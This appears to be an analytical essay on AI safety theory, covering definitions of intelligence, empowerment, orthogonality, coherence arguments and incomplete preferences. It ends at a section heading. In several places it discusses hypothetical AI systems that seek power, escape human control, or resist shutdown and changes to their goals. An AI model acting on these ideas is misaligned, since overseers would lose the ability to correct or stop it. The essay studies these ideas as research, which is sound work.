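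The post considers intelligence and telos "mostly orthogonal". Its evidence is that abstract thinking in humans happens mainly in the neocortex, separately from the parts of the brain that pursue reward. It infers that engineers could copy only the reasoning part and build intelligent systems that do not meaningfully want anything. The argument is at best suggestive, because a person's neocortex develops and works alongside the rest of the brain.

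### Whether faster learning raises the scores

The reward-sampling ratio and maximum entropy goal-directedness apply to a policy as it stands, so two systems that end up with the same policy score the same, even if one needed a thousand times more practice. In Xu and Rivera's taxi game, training a policy beyond the first few rounds made almost no difference to how sparse the classifier judged its reward to be. In the balloon experiment, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent already knows the map. Exploring it would count as error, so a faster learner would look more like an agent only because it explored less.

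In Kosoy's measure, faster learning can raise the score directly. The prior covers many environments, and a policy that quickly identifies which one it is in earns more utility on average, so fewer policies with short, fast programs can match it. But if researchers discovered a short, fast program that learned equally well, the score would fall, even though the policy's behavior hadn't changed.

An efficient learner of Chollet's kind could therefore have a high g. Suppose the utility function is the number of points that the learner's skill programs earn across a wide range of tasks. This function may be quite simple, and if efficient learning requires a long program, no policy with a short program will match the learner. Similarly, if Solomonoff induction's actions are forecasts and its utility is their accuracy, it would appear to have an infinite score in the unbounded version, because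 no program can compute the ideal forecasts.

The learner's goal in this sense is to earn whatever points the task awards. If the evaluator reversed the scoring function, the learner would produce a filter that lets spam through, and nothing in g implies that it would resist the change. An evaluator interested in goals about the outside world can instead use the measure of MacDermott and colleagues and leave the system's own score out of the target variables. A forecaster whose forecasts nobody reads then has zero goal-directedness with respect to the weather, because it can't affect the weather.

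## Intelligence defined by the pursuit of convergent instrumental goals

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent stops pulling a lever that reliably gives reward, so its Υ is low however well it plans. Likewise, an evaluator who gave reward only for staples would underrate a machine that turned everything within reach into paperclips. The machine may be a superb engineer that makes no staples because they don't serve its goal.

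One way to avoid this mistake is to score agents on things that almost any of them would need. A paperclip maker and a staple maker both need metal, energy and machinery, and a very capable one might harness the energy of stars. A 2025 definition calls an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. The words "tends to" allow for luck, much as universal intelligence does by averaging over environments, so an agent that loses its power station to a freak earthquake is no less intelligent. The definition's author calls it rough and notes that it may depend on picturing agents as maximisers of expected utility.

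### Goals as what is left over

A measure of intelligence can be used to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Decision theory usually derives behaviour from a utility function, but a mouse's brain may not contain one. The author suggests comparing agents with the same design and intelligence, and treating their remaining differences as candidates for their goals. The paperclip maker and the staple maker would behave alike for a very long time while they gathered energy and spread out. Eventually they would make different objects, and that difference matches what people would ordinarily call their goals.

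A world with three states shows how this might work. From the state "start", action L leads to "left" and action R leads to "right", and an agent that reaches either one stays there forever. The agent has no utility function, only a value V for each state, and it always moves to the most valuable state it can reach. The values are consistent only if

V(start) = max { V(left), V(right) }.

If left is worth 3 and right is worth 7, start must be worth 7, and the agent goes right. Raising both left and start to 9 produces another consistent agent, which goes left. Raising start alone to 9 violates the equation. The values of left and right can therefore be chosen freely, and together they determine the value of start. An observer could call the freely chosen values the agent's utility function.

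Finding the free values gets harder when states form long cycles or endless chains. The example also leaves out the difficult part, since its world contains nothing worth acquiring on the way to a goal. In a richer world, many changes to an agent would alter its intelligence as well as its aims. For example, an agent that also habitually dug ditches and filled them in would have less time and energy for everything else.

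### Objections to the definition

A reader objected that instrumental goals matter only in games with several turns, whereas intelligence is a property of an agent playing any game. For example, someone answering a single mathematics question has no need to gather resources. The author granted the example but replied that the important cases, such as inventing new technology, take many turns. Scoring a single question by accuracy, the obvious measure, would also rate a system that deliberately gave wrong answers as unintelligent. The author wanted a measure that could detect intelligence in a system whose aims differ from the examiner's, and was mainly interested in risks from AI. That focus is reasonable, but it leaves the definition narrower than the ordinary meaning of "intelligence".

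Patience causes a different problem. Suppose two agents plan equally well, and each can either have one unit of what it values now or spend three rounds building a power station and then have ten. An agent that discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per round values the power station at 10 × 0.9^3, or about 7.3, and builds it. An agent with a factor of 0.4 values it at 0.64 and takes the single unit. Both choose correctly given what they want, but only the patient agent acquires energy, so it gets the higher score. The author accepts that intelligence in this sense should usually rise with patience, though an extremely patient agent might waste effort on unlikely schemes to avert the heat death of the universe. Comparing only equally patient agents would avoid the problem, but an evaluator would have to know something about their preferences before measuring their intelligence.

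The definition also makes instrumental convergence true by stipulation. If "intelligent" means good at getting energy and influence, then saying that intelligent agents get them tells us nothing about the world. The factual question is then whether systems that score well on other measures, such as learning speed, also score well on this one. There is also no agreed list of instrumental goals to score. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), researchers still lack a satisfactory general formalisation of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not count power-seeking among them. An evaluator who followed him would rank agents differently from one who put power at the top of the list.

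### Empowerment

In discussing the proposal with readers, its author pointed to two older ideas that put numbers on the ability to reach many futures. One is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Formally,

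empowerment = max I(A; S),

where A is an action or sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity. It is the most information that someone could send by choosing actions to a receiver who sees only the result.

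When every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In a maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. With open floor on all sides, it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. It can reach four squares beside a single wall (2 bits) and only two at the end of a corridor (1 bit).

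Empowerment is defined as a maximum over the ways of choosing actions because different actions can have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chose all 100 equally often, the result would carry less than a tenth of a bit of information about which action it took. The agent's empowerment is one bit, because its actions have only two distinct effects.

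Salge and colleagues regard zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid dying or getting stuck without being told to. But it will not seek out the end of a corridor, even if a person wants it to go there, because it would have few options there.

Empowerment measures an agent's situation more than its skill. The calculation assumes that the agent's controller can choose any action, so a chess master and a beginner in the same position have the same empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which uses empowerment per joule of energy as a measure, accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the body and environment together. Using empowerment to measure skill would require testing how well an agent reaches states where its empowerment is high.

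Having many options is also different from having useful ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways a robot could assist a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. In the first, the person can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step, but the switches have nothing to do with the goals. This allows 8^3 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can never succeed. In the second, the switches are frozen, but the person can go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or to none. This allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, but the person can always succeed. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first way.

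Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast this with a measure by Heitzig and Potham, which combines the person's chances of attaining each goal on a list. This measure is much closer to what the 2025 definition requires, since an instrumental goal is a means to other goals. But someone has to choose the goals on the list, and a different list could favour different means.

### Causal entropic forces

The other idea comes from physics. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposed a force that pushes a system towards states with a greater variety of future paths. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that, under this principle, all available future paths are equally probable, so the chance of moving to a state is proportional to the number of paths that lead on from it. If a step to the left opens 30 paths and a step to the right opens 10, the system goes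 left three times in four.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) retells one of Wissner-Gross and Freer's examples, in which a cart carries a pole on a hinge. The force moves the cart to keep the pole upright, because an upright pole can still move in many different ways. Wissner-Gross and Freer also reported behaviour resembling tool use and social cooperation in simple simulated systems. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* presented the theory as a reversal of the usual science-fiction plot, in which machines become intelligent and then decide to take over. In the theory, the impulse to control the future comes first and intelligent behaviour stems from it.

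*Comment* (2013), a reply to the theory, disputes its mathematics. It argues that if random disturbances are equally strong everywhere and time advances in steps, the entropy of the future paths is the same from every starting point, so the force is zero. A related quantity, relative entropy, could produce a force, but it depends on a term that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. Even if the theory is repaired, the force doesn't act on an ordinary cart. Someone has to build a controller that works out the possible futures and steers towards variety. The balancing cart is therefore evidence of what a preference for open options can produce, but not of where such a preference comes from.

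### Does the most intelligent agent maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that an agent with the highest possible Υ also seeks power for its own sake. The paper studies Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Elliot Catt and colleagues devised in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour, estimates how much reward would follow each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate, instead of searching through every possible plan.

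Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI that penalises the gap between its prediction of its own actions, ζ, and AIXI's policy, π*. They then show that this gap appears in a formula for variational empowerment, an approximation that researchers use because exact empowerment is usually too hard to compute:

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. The sum runs over the coming steps. The paper argues that as Self-AIXI learns to act like AIXI, D shrinks to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

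This argument relies on Catt and colleagues' theorem that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's in the long run if the true environment has a nonzero prior probability and the agent considers a rich enough set of policies. Hayashi and Takahashi also assume unlimited computing power and memory, and an agent that can approximate empowerment tractably. They describe their results as primarily conceptual and report no experiments.

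Two steps in the argument go beyond the theorem. First, an agent can earn as much reward as AIXI without acting like it. If two levers give the same reward and AIXI always pulls the left one, an agent that always pulls the right one earns just as much, but D is infinite. Second, closing the gap makes the approximation accurate but does not increase empowerment itself. At the end of the corridor in the maze, an agent's estimate might rise from 0.4 bits to the correct value of 1 bit without the agent moving. The formula gives it no reason to move to the open floor, where it would have 2.32 bits.

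Maximising empowerment and pursuing a goal also require different behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an agent has to vary its actions at random to use the channel's full capacity, whereas an agent pursuing a goal tends to settle on the best action. Hayashi and Takahashi recommend empowerment as a drive to explore, but Salge and colleagues say it is not designed for exploration and works best once an agent knows its surroundings.

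Hayashi and Takahashi imagine an agent that can enter a region with many possible actions or one with few, for the same immediate reward. An agent with a bonus for empowerment would prefer the region with more actions, even if it had no further use for them. Designers who add such a bonus to help a system learn may therefore also make it value control for its own sake. This warning applies to a particular design and does not imply that every agent with a high Υ values control in the same way.

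### What each definition does to the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Whether this is true depends largely on what intelligence means. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, defines intelligence as efficiency at achieving goals, which makes the thesis easy to accept. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could also count as intelligence. In that case, a brilliant agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips is close to a contradiction.

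| What counts as intelligence | Final goals that can go with a high score |
|---|---|
| Earning reward in many environments | Reward itself, or any goal that leads the agent to collect it |
| Learning efficiently | Any goal, or none, that does not interfere with learning the tasks |
| Predicting accurately | Any goal, or none, that does not distort the forecasts |
| Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence | Goals that are simple to state but hard to achieve |
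| Achieving convergent instrumental goals | Goals that time, energy and influence help to achieve |
| Judging which goals are worth pursuing | Only goals that pass the judgement |

Skill at prediction does not determine a mind's goals. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that good predictors come to agree because there is only one world to predict. Two minds that are equally good at steering the world may still steer it toward different outcomes.

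Under the instrumental-goals definition, the thesis holds for goals such as making paperclips or staples, but it has exceptions. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible will acquire very little, even if it plans its death cleverly. Some goals may even raise an agent's score. The definition's author imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics and like certain arrangements of matter without knowing that these are quantum computers. Building them would give these agents computing power that other Newtonian agents lack. Bostrom's "more or less" allows for such exceptions.

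A definition of intelligence can settle only what is possible. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the orthogonality thesis as a theoretical possibility and then using it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the thesis on grounds of likelihood. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is tied to values, in that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is good evidence about organisms, but it bears on AI only if training ties learning to values in a similar way.

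### Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in a different sense in each of its two premises. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. This premise is about general intelligence, meaning abilities like those of humans but greater. The second premise, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense, but that no single sense makes both true.

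If the intelligence is general throughout, the system might give up its goal of making paperclips, because people sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them, and a system that surpasses people in every respect should be able to do the same. If the intelligence is purely instrumental, it is harder to see the danger. A program that only searches for good moves has no information about anything outside the board, and today's superhuman game players are no threat to humanity. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can realise this could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find such a limit arbitrary, though they accept that badly designed instrumental AI could do great damage.

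Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the line is not arbitrary. An AI that considers replacing its goal can only judge the new goal by the standard of the old one. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep its goal. The exceptions are unusual cases in which changing the goal would itself lead to more paperclips, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip if the maximiser keeps its goal and promises to make 10^17 paperclips if it changes it.

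In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and still have no motive to act on them. To undermine the orthogonality thesis, he argues, one would have to show that a system needs particular final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. Present methods provide evidence against such a requirement, since engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including a video-game score that it collects by moving in circles. He leaves open whether equally varied rewards could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

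If there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them, then the paperclip maximiser would change its behaviour. Häggström concedes that this would defeat much of his argument, and that his appeal to stable final goals is then somewhat circular, but he doubts that all three conditions hold. Dung is not reassured even by the view that sincere moral judgements always motivate, because a machine could still say killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and the view would imply only that its moral judgement was not sincere.

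These replies show that an agent with a fixed final goal would have little reason to give it up, but not that a highly intelligent system would have such a goal in the first place. A person who tries one career after another has no settled standard like the one Häggström's maximiser applies, and neither does a learner of Chollet's kind that gets its goal from each new task.

The instrumental-goals definition could provide the single sense of intelligence that Müller and Cannon could not find. An agent that scores high enough under this definition is good at gaining resources and influence and at staying in operation, so it might well escape human control, and it could still want to make either paperclips or staples. But the other premise would then need more support, because developers who expect to build systems that learn quickly or predict well would still need a reason to think that those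 systems will be intelligent in this sense too.

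## Whether avoiding exploitation requires a utility function

A well-known argument holds that any sufficiently capable system must have a coherent goal, whichever measure of intelligence it does well on. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on the website Arbital, starts by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is academically popular. The usual answer is that a system that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values. The argument has four steps:

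1. A capable system will not accept a sure loss, meaning a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards whatever happens.
2. A system whose preferences violate certain axioms will accept a sure loss if it meets the right series of offers.
3. A capable system therefore satisfies the axioms, and so acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. A system that acts in this way has a goal.

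### The axioms and the money pump

The axioms, usually those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, apply to preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with only one.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
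- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

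An observer can work out an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose an agent likes apples best and cherries least, so the observer assigns them utilities of 1 and 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry, the banana has a utility of 0.7. Suppose the agent then chooses between a 50% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of an apple, with a cherry otherwise in both cases. The agent must choose the second lottery, because a banana is as good as a 70% chance of an apple, which makes the first lottery only as good as a 35% chance of an apple.

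People often break these rules. Many would take a certain $1 million over a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet many of the same people would take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing this with nothing in both options produces the second choice, so by independence anyone who prefers the certain $1 million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. This is called the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais.

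A money pump is a series of trades that exploits a violation. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for a swap. It starts with an apple and pays a dollar to swap it for a cherry, a second dollar to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple. It now has the same apple and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the trades.

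### What the theorems prove

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states which preferences a utility function can represent, but not whether an agent with other preferences will suffer losses. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that AI safety researchers had cited for the second step of the argument. He found no proof among them that every agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

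Some of the results do involve sure losses, but they don't prove that avoiding exploitation requires a utility function. Dutch book arguments concern beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. This person will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, and so will spend $1.20 to get a dollar. The example shows why probabilities should add up to 1, but it puts no limits on what the person wants. According to the complete class theorem, a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

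Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of Thornley's post that theorems always have assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem of his own about an agent that puts a price on every switch between possible worlds. If nobody can money-pump this agent, and it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, then it would demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out preferences that run in a circle, which is much weaker than showing that the agent has a utility function. Shah acknowledged that his theorem assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every switch can compare any two worlds. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

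### Preferences with gaps

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either, but will prefer one if someone adds a dollar to it. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person who can't rank these may still be unable to rank them after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. An agent with such a gap will still choose something when it has to, so the fact that it chooses doesn't show that its preferences are complete.

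No utility function can represent such a gap. It would have to assign the egg and the album equal utility, and likewise the album and the egg with a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but the person prefers it with the dollar. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to cover them.

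Preference gaps also allow a money pump. A person who has the egg and a dollar may exchange them for the album, since neither is better, and then exchange the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. However, this person's preferences don't require making both exchanges. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down, which prevents the loss. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg and the dollar for the album will not exchange it for the egg alone.

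Thornley also shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent gives up A and must then choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy requires C. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. If the agent doesn't know which trades are coming, Thornley blames any loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

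The failure of this pump also affects the arguments for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for all four axioms in a 2022 book, but Thornley points out that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The pump with the three fruits still works against a strict circle of preferences. The argument for continuity is weaker in any case. An agent that pays a penny to avoid any risk of a disaster, however tiny, violates continuity, but it gets a little safety in return, so its loss is not certain.

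A participant in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* urged Thornley to describe a concrete case in which a highly intelligent and economically useful system has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem very dumb. Thornley answered that he was working on it. The request is fair, because his policy shows that such a system could avoid sure losses but doesn't show that developers' methods would produce one.

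### Whether such an agent would complete its preferences

The main published objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences would do better by completing them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, treat such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David share a pizza and occasionally get an offer to change the topping. Their utilities for the toppings, excluding the best and worst, are as follows.

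| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. The two probabilities are set to keep the chance of ending up with anchovy the same, so the contract makes pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely. If it moves ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, John and David each gain 0.1 on average. They also become more like a single agent with the complete ranking pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell infer that a system with such gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit itself to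 complete ones.

They describe the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous and list several problems with it. The committee plans ahead when it signs the contract, even though it ignores the future when it trades. The members also have to agree on which offers are likely, since a contract that looks fair to John may look bad to David if he expects many more offers of pepperoni.

The committee loses out because it refuses every trade that either member dislikes, but an agent with gaps doesn't have to follow this rule. Under Thornley's policy, it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without a contract. If it starts with pepperoni and trades it for anchovy, it can't then trade the anchovy for mushroom. The contract therefore improves on one way of handling gaps, but it doesn't show that every agent with gaps would gain by closing them.

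Still, on any one series of trades, an agent that follows Thornley's policy may be hard to distinguish from one with complete preferences. The person who swaps the egg and the dollar for the album and then refuses the egg alone behaves like someone who likes the album best. The difference appears only when his choices are compared across different histories. If he had started with the album, he might have exchanged it for the egg alone. Wentworth and Lorell treat the question as important for safety because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist being shut down. If a system filled in its missing preferences by itself, the proposal would fail.

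### Whether a capable system must avoid every sure loss

The first step of the argument can fail too. A system gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody will offer, and checking its preferences for consistency takes effort it could put into something else. Suppose, for example, that a company's three directors rank projects X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Such a board is exploitable in theory, yet companies with voting boards compete successfully.

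Wentworth and Lorell (2024) reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* that the case for coherence doesn't depend on traders who exploit people, because agents constantly face choices that no trader sets up. A courier who drives back and forth between two towns because he keeps changing his mind wastes fuel without anyone cheating him. This makes the pressure towards coherence more realistic, but that pressure is strongest for choices that come up often and have serious consequences when made badly. A capable system may therefore have consistent preferences about fuel but inconsistent ones about lotteries it never encounters.

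### From a utility function to a goal

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, grants that a superintelligent agent would look coherent to us, because it could notice any mistake that we could, but he denies that this coherence implies a goal. Every policy maximises some utility function, so an agent can maximise expected utility without behaving as if it had a goal. Most of the axioms concern probabilities. In a world without chance, they require only that the agent's preferences between outcomes be transitive, and any ranking of whole histories is transitive.

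Shah argues against inferring goal-directedness from intelligence alone. His post leaves aside the separate claim that people are especially likely to build goal-directed agents.

One reply is to restrict what the utility function may be about. Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem concerns a world without chance, in which only the final state has value. For example, a robot can move between any of three rooms each minute, but only its location at noon matters, and it always stays in the room where it starts. If one room were worth more than another, a robot that started in the less valuable room ought to move to the better one. The robot's policy is therefore optimal only if all the rooms are worth the same. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the policies that are optimal only when all final states have equal value are exactly those whose choices contradict one another across all the final states.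 They add that the result extends to nearly optimal policies. If the robot's policy always comes within a small amount of the best possible value, the rooms can differ in value only slightly.

The robot's behaviour is easy to explain if its utility function can also assign value to what happens before noon, because the function can then reward it for each minute it stays put. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence restricts behaviour when a system is trying to influence the distant future, and that if an incoherent system maximises any utility function, its immediate goals must outweigh its distant ones. They call the theorem a toy because it leaves out uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

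This is a good answer to the objection that coherence never rules anything out. But the theorem assumes that only the final state matters, so it can't show that a given AI system cares about final states. The reason to think so has to come from elsewhere, such as how developers train the system. Grading a system only on whether its finished program works gives it a reason to care about the result, while grading each line as it appears may not.

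Another reply, Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, allows any utility function but tests whether modelling the system as maximising one is the best way to predict it, much like the measures that compare description lengths. A twitching robot fails this test because a short program that prints "twitch" predicts it just as well. Fernandez thinks that for most systems more intelligent than we are, the best model will be an expected-utility maximiser, or something near it. Shah replied that passing the test doesn't show that a system is dangerous, since many people without technical training can best predict a laptop by supposing that it wants something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world.

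### Pressure towards coherence

In her essay for AI Impacts, Grace accepts that coherence excludes no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. In her argument, coherence depends on whether a system's choices fit the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer could invent preferences to fit those choices.

Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It offers $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant and its makers then have a reason to change how it behaves.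 It may also lose business to a more consistent competitor.

Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average. Two drivers with different destinations who keep taking turns at the wheel won't get as far in any direction as either would alone. She also expects a reformed system to resemble its earlier self. A creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to start wanting to ride a dolphin.

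The creature with the balls can also avoid waste without settling on a single exchange rate. The range of rates it accepts is a preferential gap in Thornley's sense. If it trades 15 blue balls for a red one and then trades the red one for 10 blue ones, it loses five blue balls. But if it follows Thornley's policy, it will refuse the second trade, because 10 blue balls are worse than the 15 it gave up. The pressure Grace describes is therefore a stronger reason to expect less waste than to expect a single fixed exchange rate.

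She is careful not to overstate the argument. It may not apply to a system without anything like preferences, and nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and she notes that they still fall for the Allais paradox. Even if the pressure is real, it makes existing preferences more effective and does not explain how a system without preferences would acquire them.

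### Learners that start each task afresh

Chollet's learner starts every task afresh and carries no gains or losses from one task to the next, so nobody can money-pump it across tasks. Suppose three tasks each offer a swap for a dollar. The first awards points for ending with a cherry instead of an apple, the second for a banana instead of a cherry, and the third for an apple instead of a banana. An efficient learner will generate a program that accepts the swap in every task, and whoever pays the fees will lose three dollars and gain nothing. But the learner has no preference among the fruits. The cycle is in the scoring functions, so the pump exploits the evaluator who wrote them.

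The reset does not prevent exploitation within a task. If a trading game awards points for the money left at the end, a skill program that loses money by trading in circles will score badly. To do well on many such games, a learner must generate programs that avoid these losses. This makes the programs coherent about money within the game, because the score depends on it, but it does not give the learner a preference that lasts after the game ends.

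This changes for a lifelong learner, which keeps what it has learned and must divide a limited amount of time or computing power between tasks. Suppose it has one hour to practice on Monday and another on Tuesday. Monday's hour can earn one point in email or two in chess. Because of the training material available on Tuesday, that day's hour can earn two points in email or one in chess.

| Monday's hour | Tuesday's hour | Email points | Chess points |
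|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Chess | 1 | 1 |
| Chess | Email | 2 | 2 |
| Email | Email | 3 | 0 |
| Chess | Chess | 0 | 3 |

Suppose a learner has one hour to practise each day. On Monday, the hour can earn one point in email or two in chess, and on Tuesday it can earn two in email or one in chess. If the learner practises email on Monday and chess on Tuesday, it gets one point in each, when swapping the days would have earned two in each. Monday's choice makes sense only if a point in email is worth at least two in chess, and Tuesday's only if a point in chess is worth at least two in email. No positive weights fit both choices. The learner has wasted its limited hours by using them inconsistently, even though no trader exploited it.

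Giving each task a fixed weight would prevent this waste. Chollet's learner does not need weights, but a lifelong learner has to divide its time among tasks, so it must either get weights from its user or use its own. Its own weights would be a lasting preference that did not come from any single task, and Chollet's definition of intelligence does not require such a preference.

Thornley's policy is an alternative to fixed weights. If a learner knew both days' returns in advance and practised email on Monday, switching to chess on Tuesday would leave it with one point in each, which is worse than the two in each it had passed up. Under the policy, it would therefore practise email again and finish with three points in email. This is one of the three efficient results in the table, and the learner might reach a different one with its next budget. But the policy requires remembering what was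 turned down, so a learner that resets between tasks cannot follow it.

Consistent weights still don't determine how the learner would respond if its user changed them. Two learners can both spend every hour without waste but respond differently. One that values points at whatever weights the user currently sets loses nothing by its own standards when the user starts to care more about chess, while one that values points permanently at its original weights does lose, and so has some reason to prevent the change.

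## What selection theorems prove about competent systems

Coherence arguments start by assuming that an agent avoids sure losses. Some researchers instead start with broad competence and try to prove what any broadly competent system must contain. John Wentworth calls such results selection theorems, and his *Selection Theorems* proposes a programme for finding them. The selection can come from evolution, neural network training, or a market that drives unprofitable firms out of business.

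Wentworth wants to find the "type signature" of an agent, a programming term for the kinds of input a function takes and output it returns. A goal, for example, could be a utility function over the outcomes of bets, as in coherence theorems, or over states of the world. Wentworth thinks human goals concern variables in people's own models of the world. A parent wants a child to be safe, and a forged message saying the child is safe would not fulfil that wish. According to *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a selection theorem typically assumes some parts of the type signature and derives others. It matters which parts it assumes, because a theorem that assumes a goal can't also show that competent systems have one.

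### The good regulator theorem

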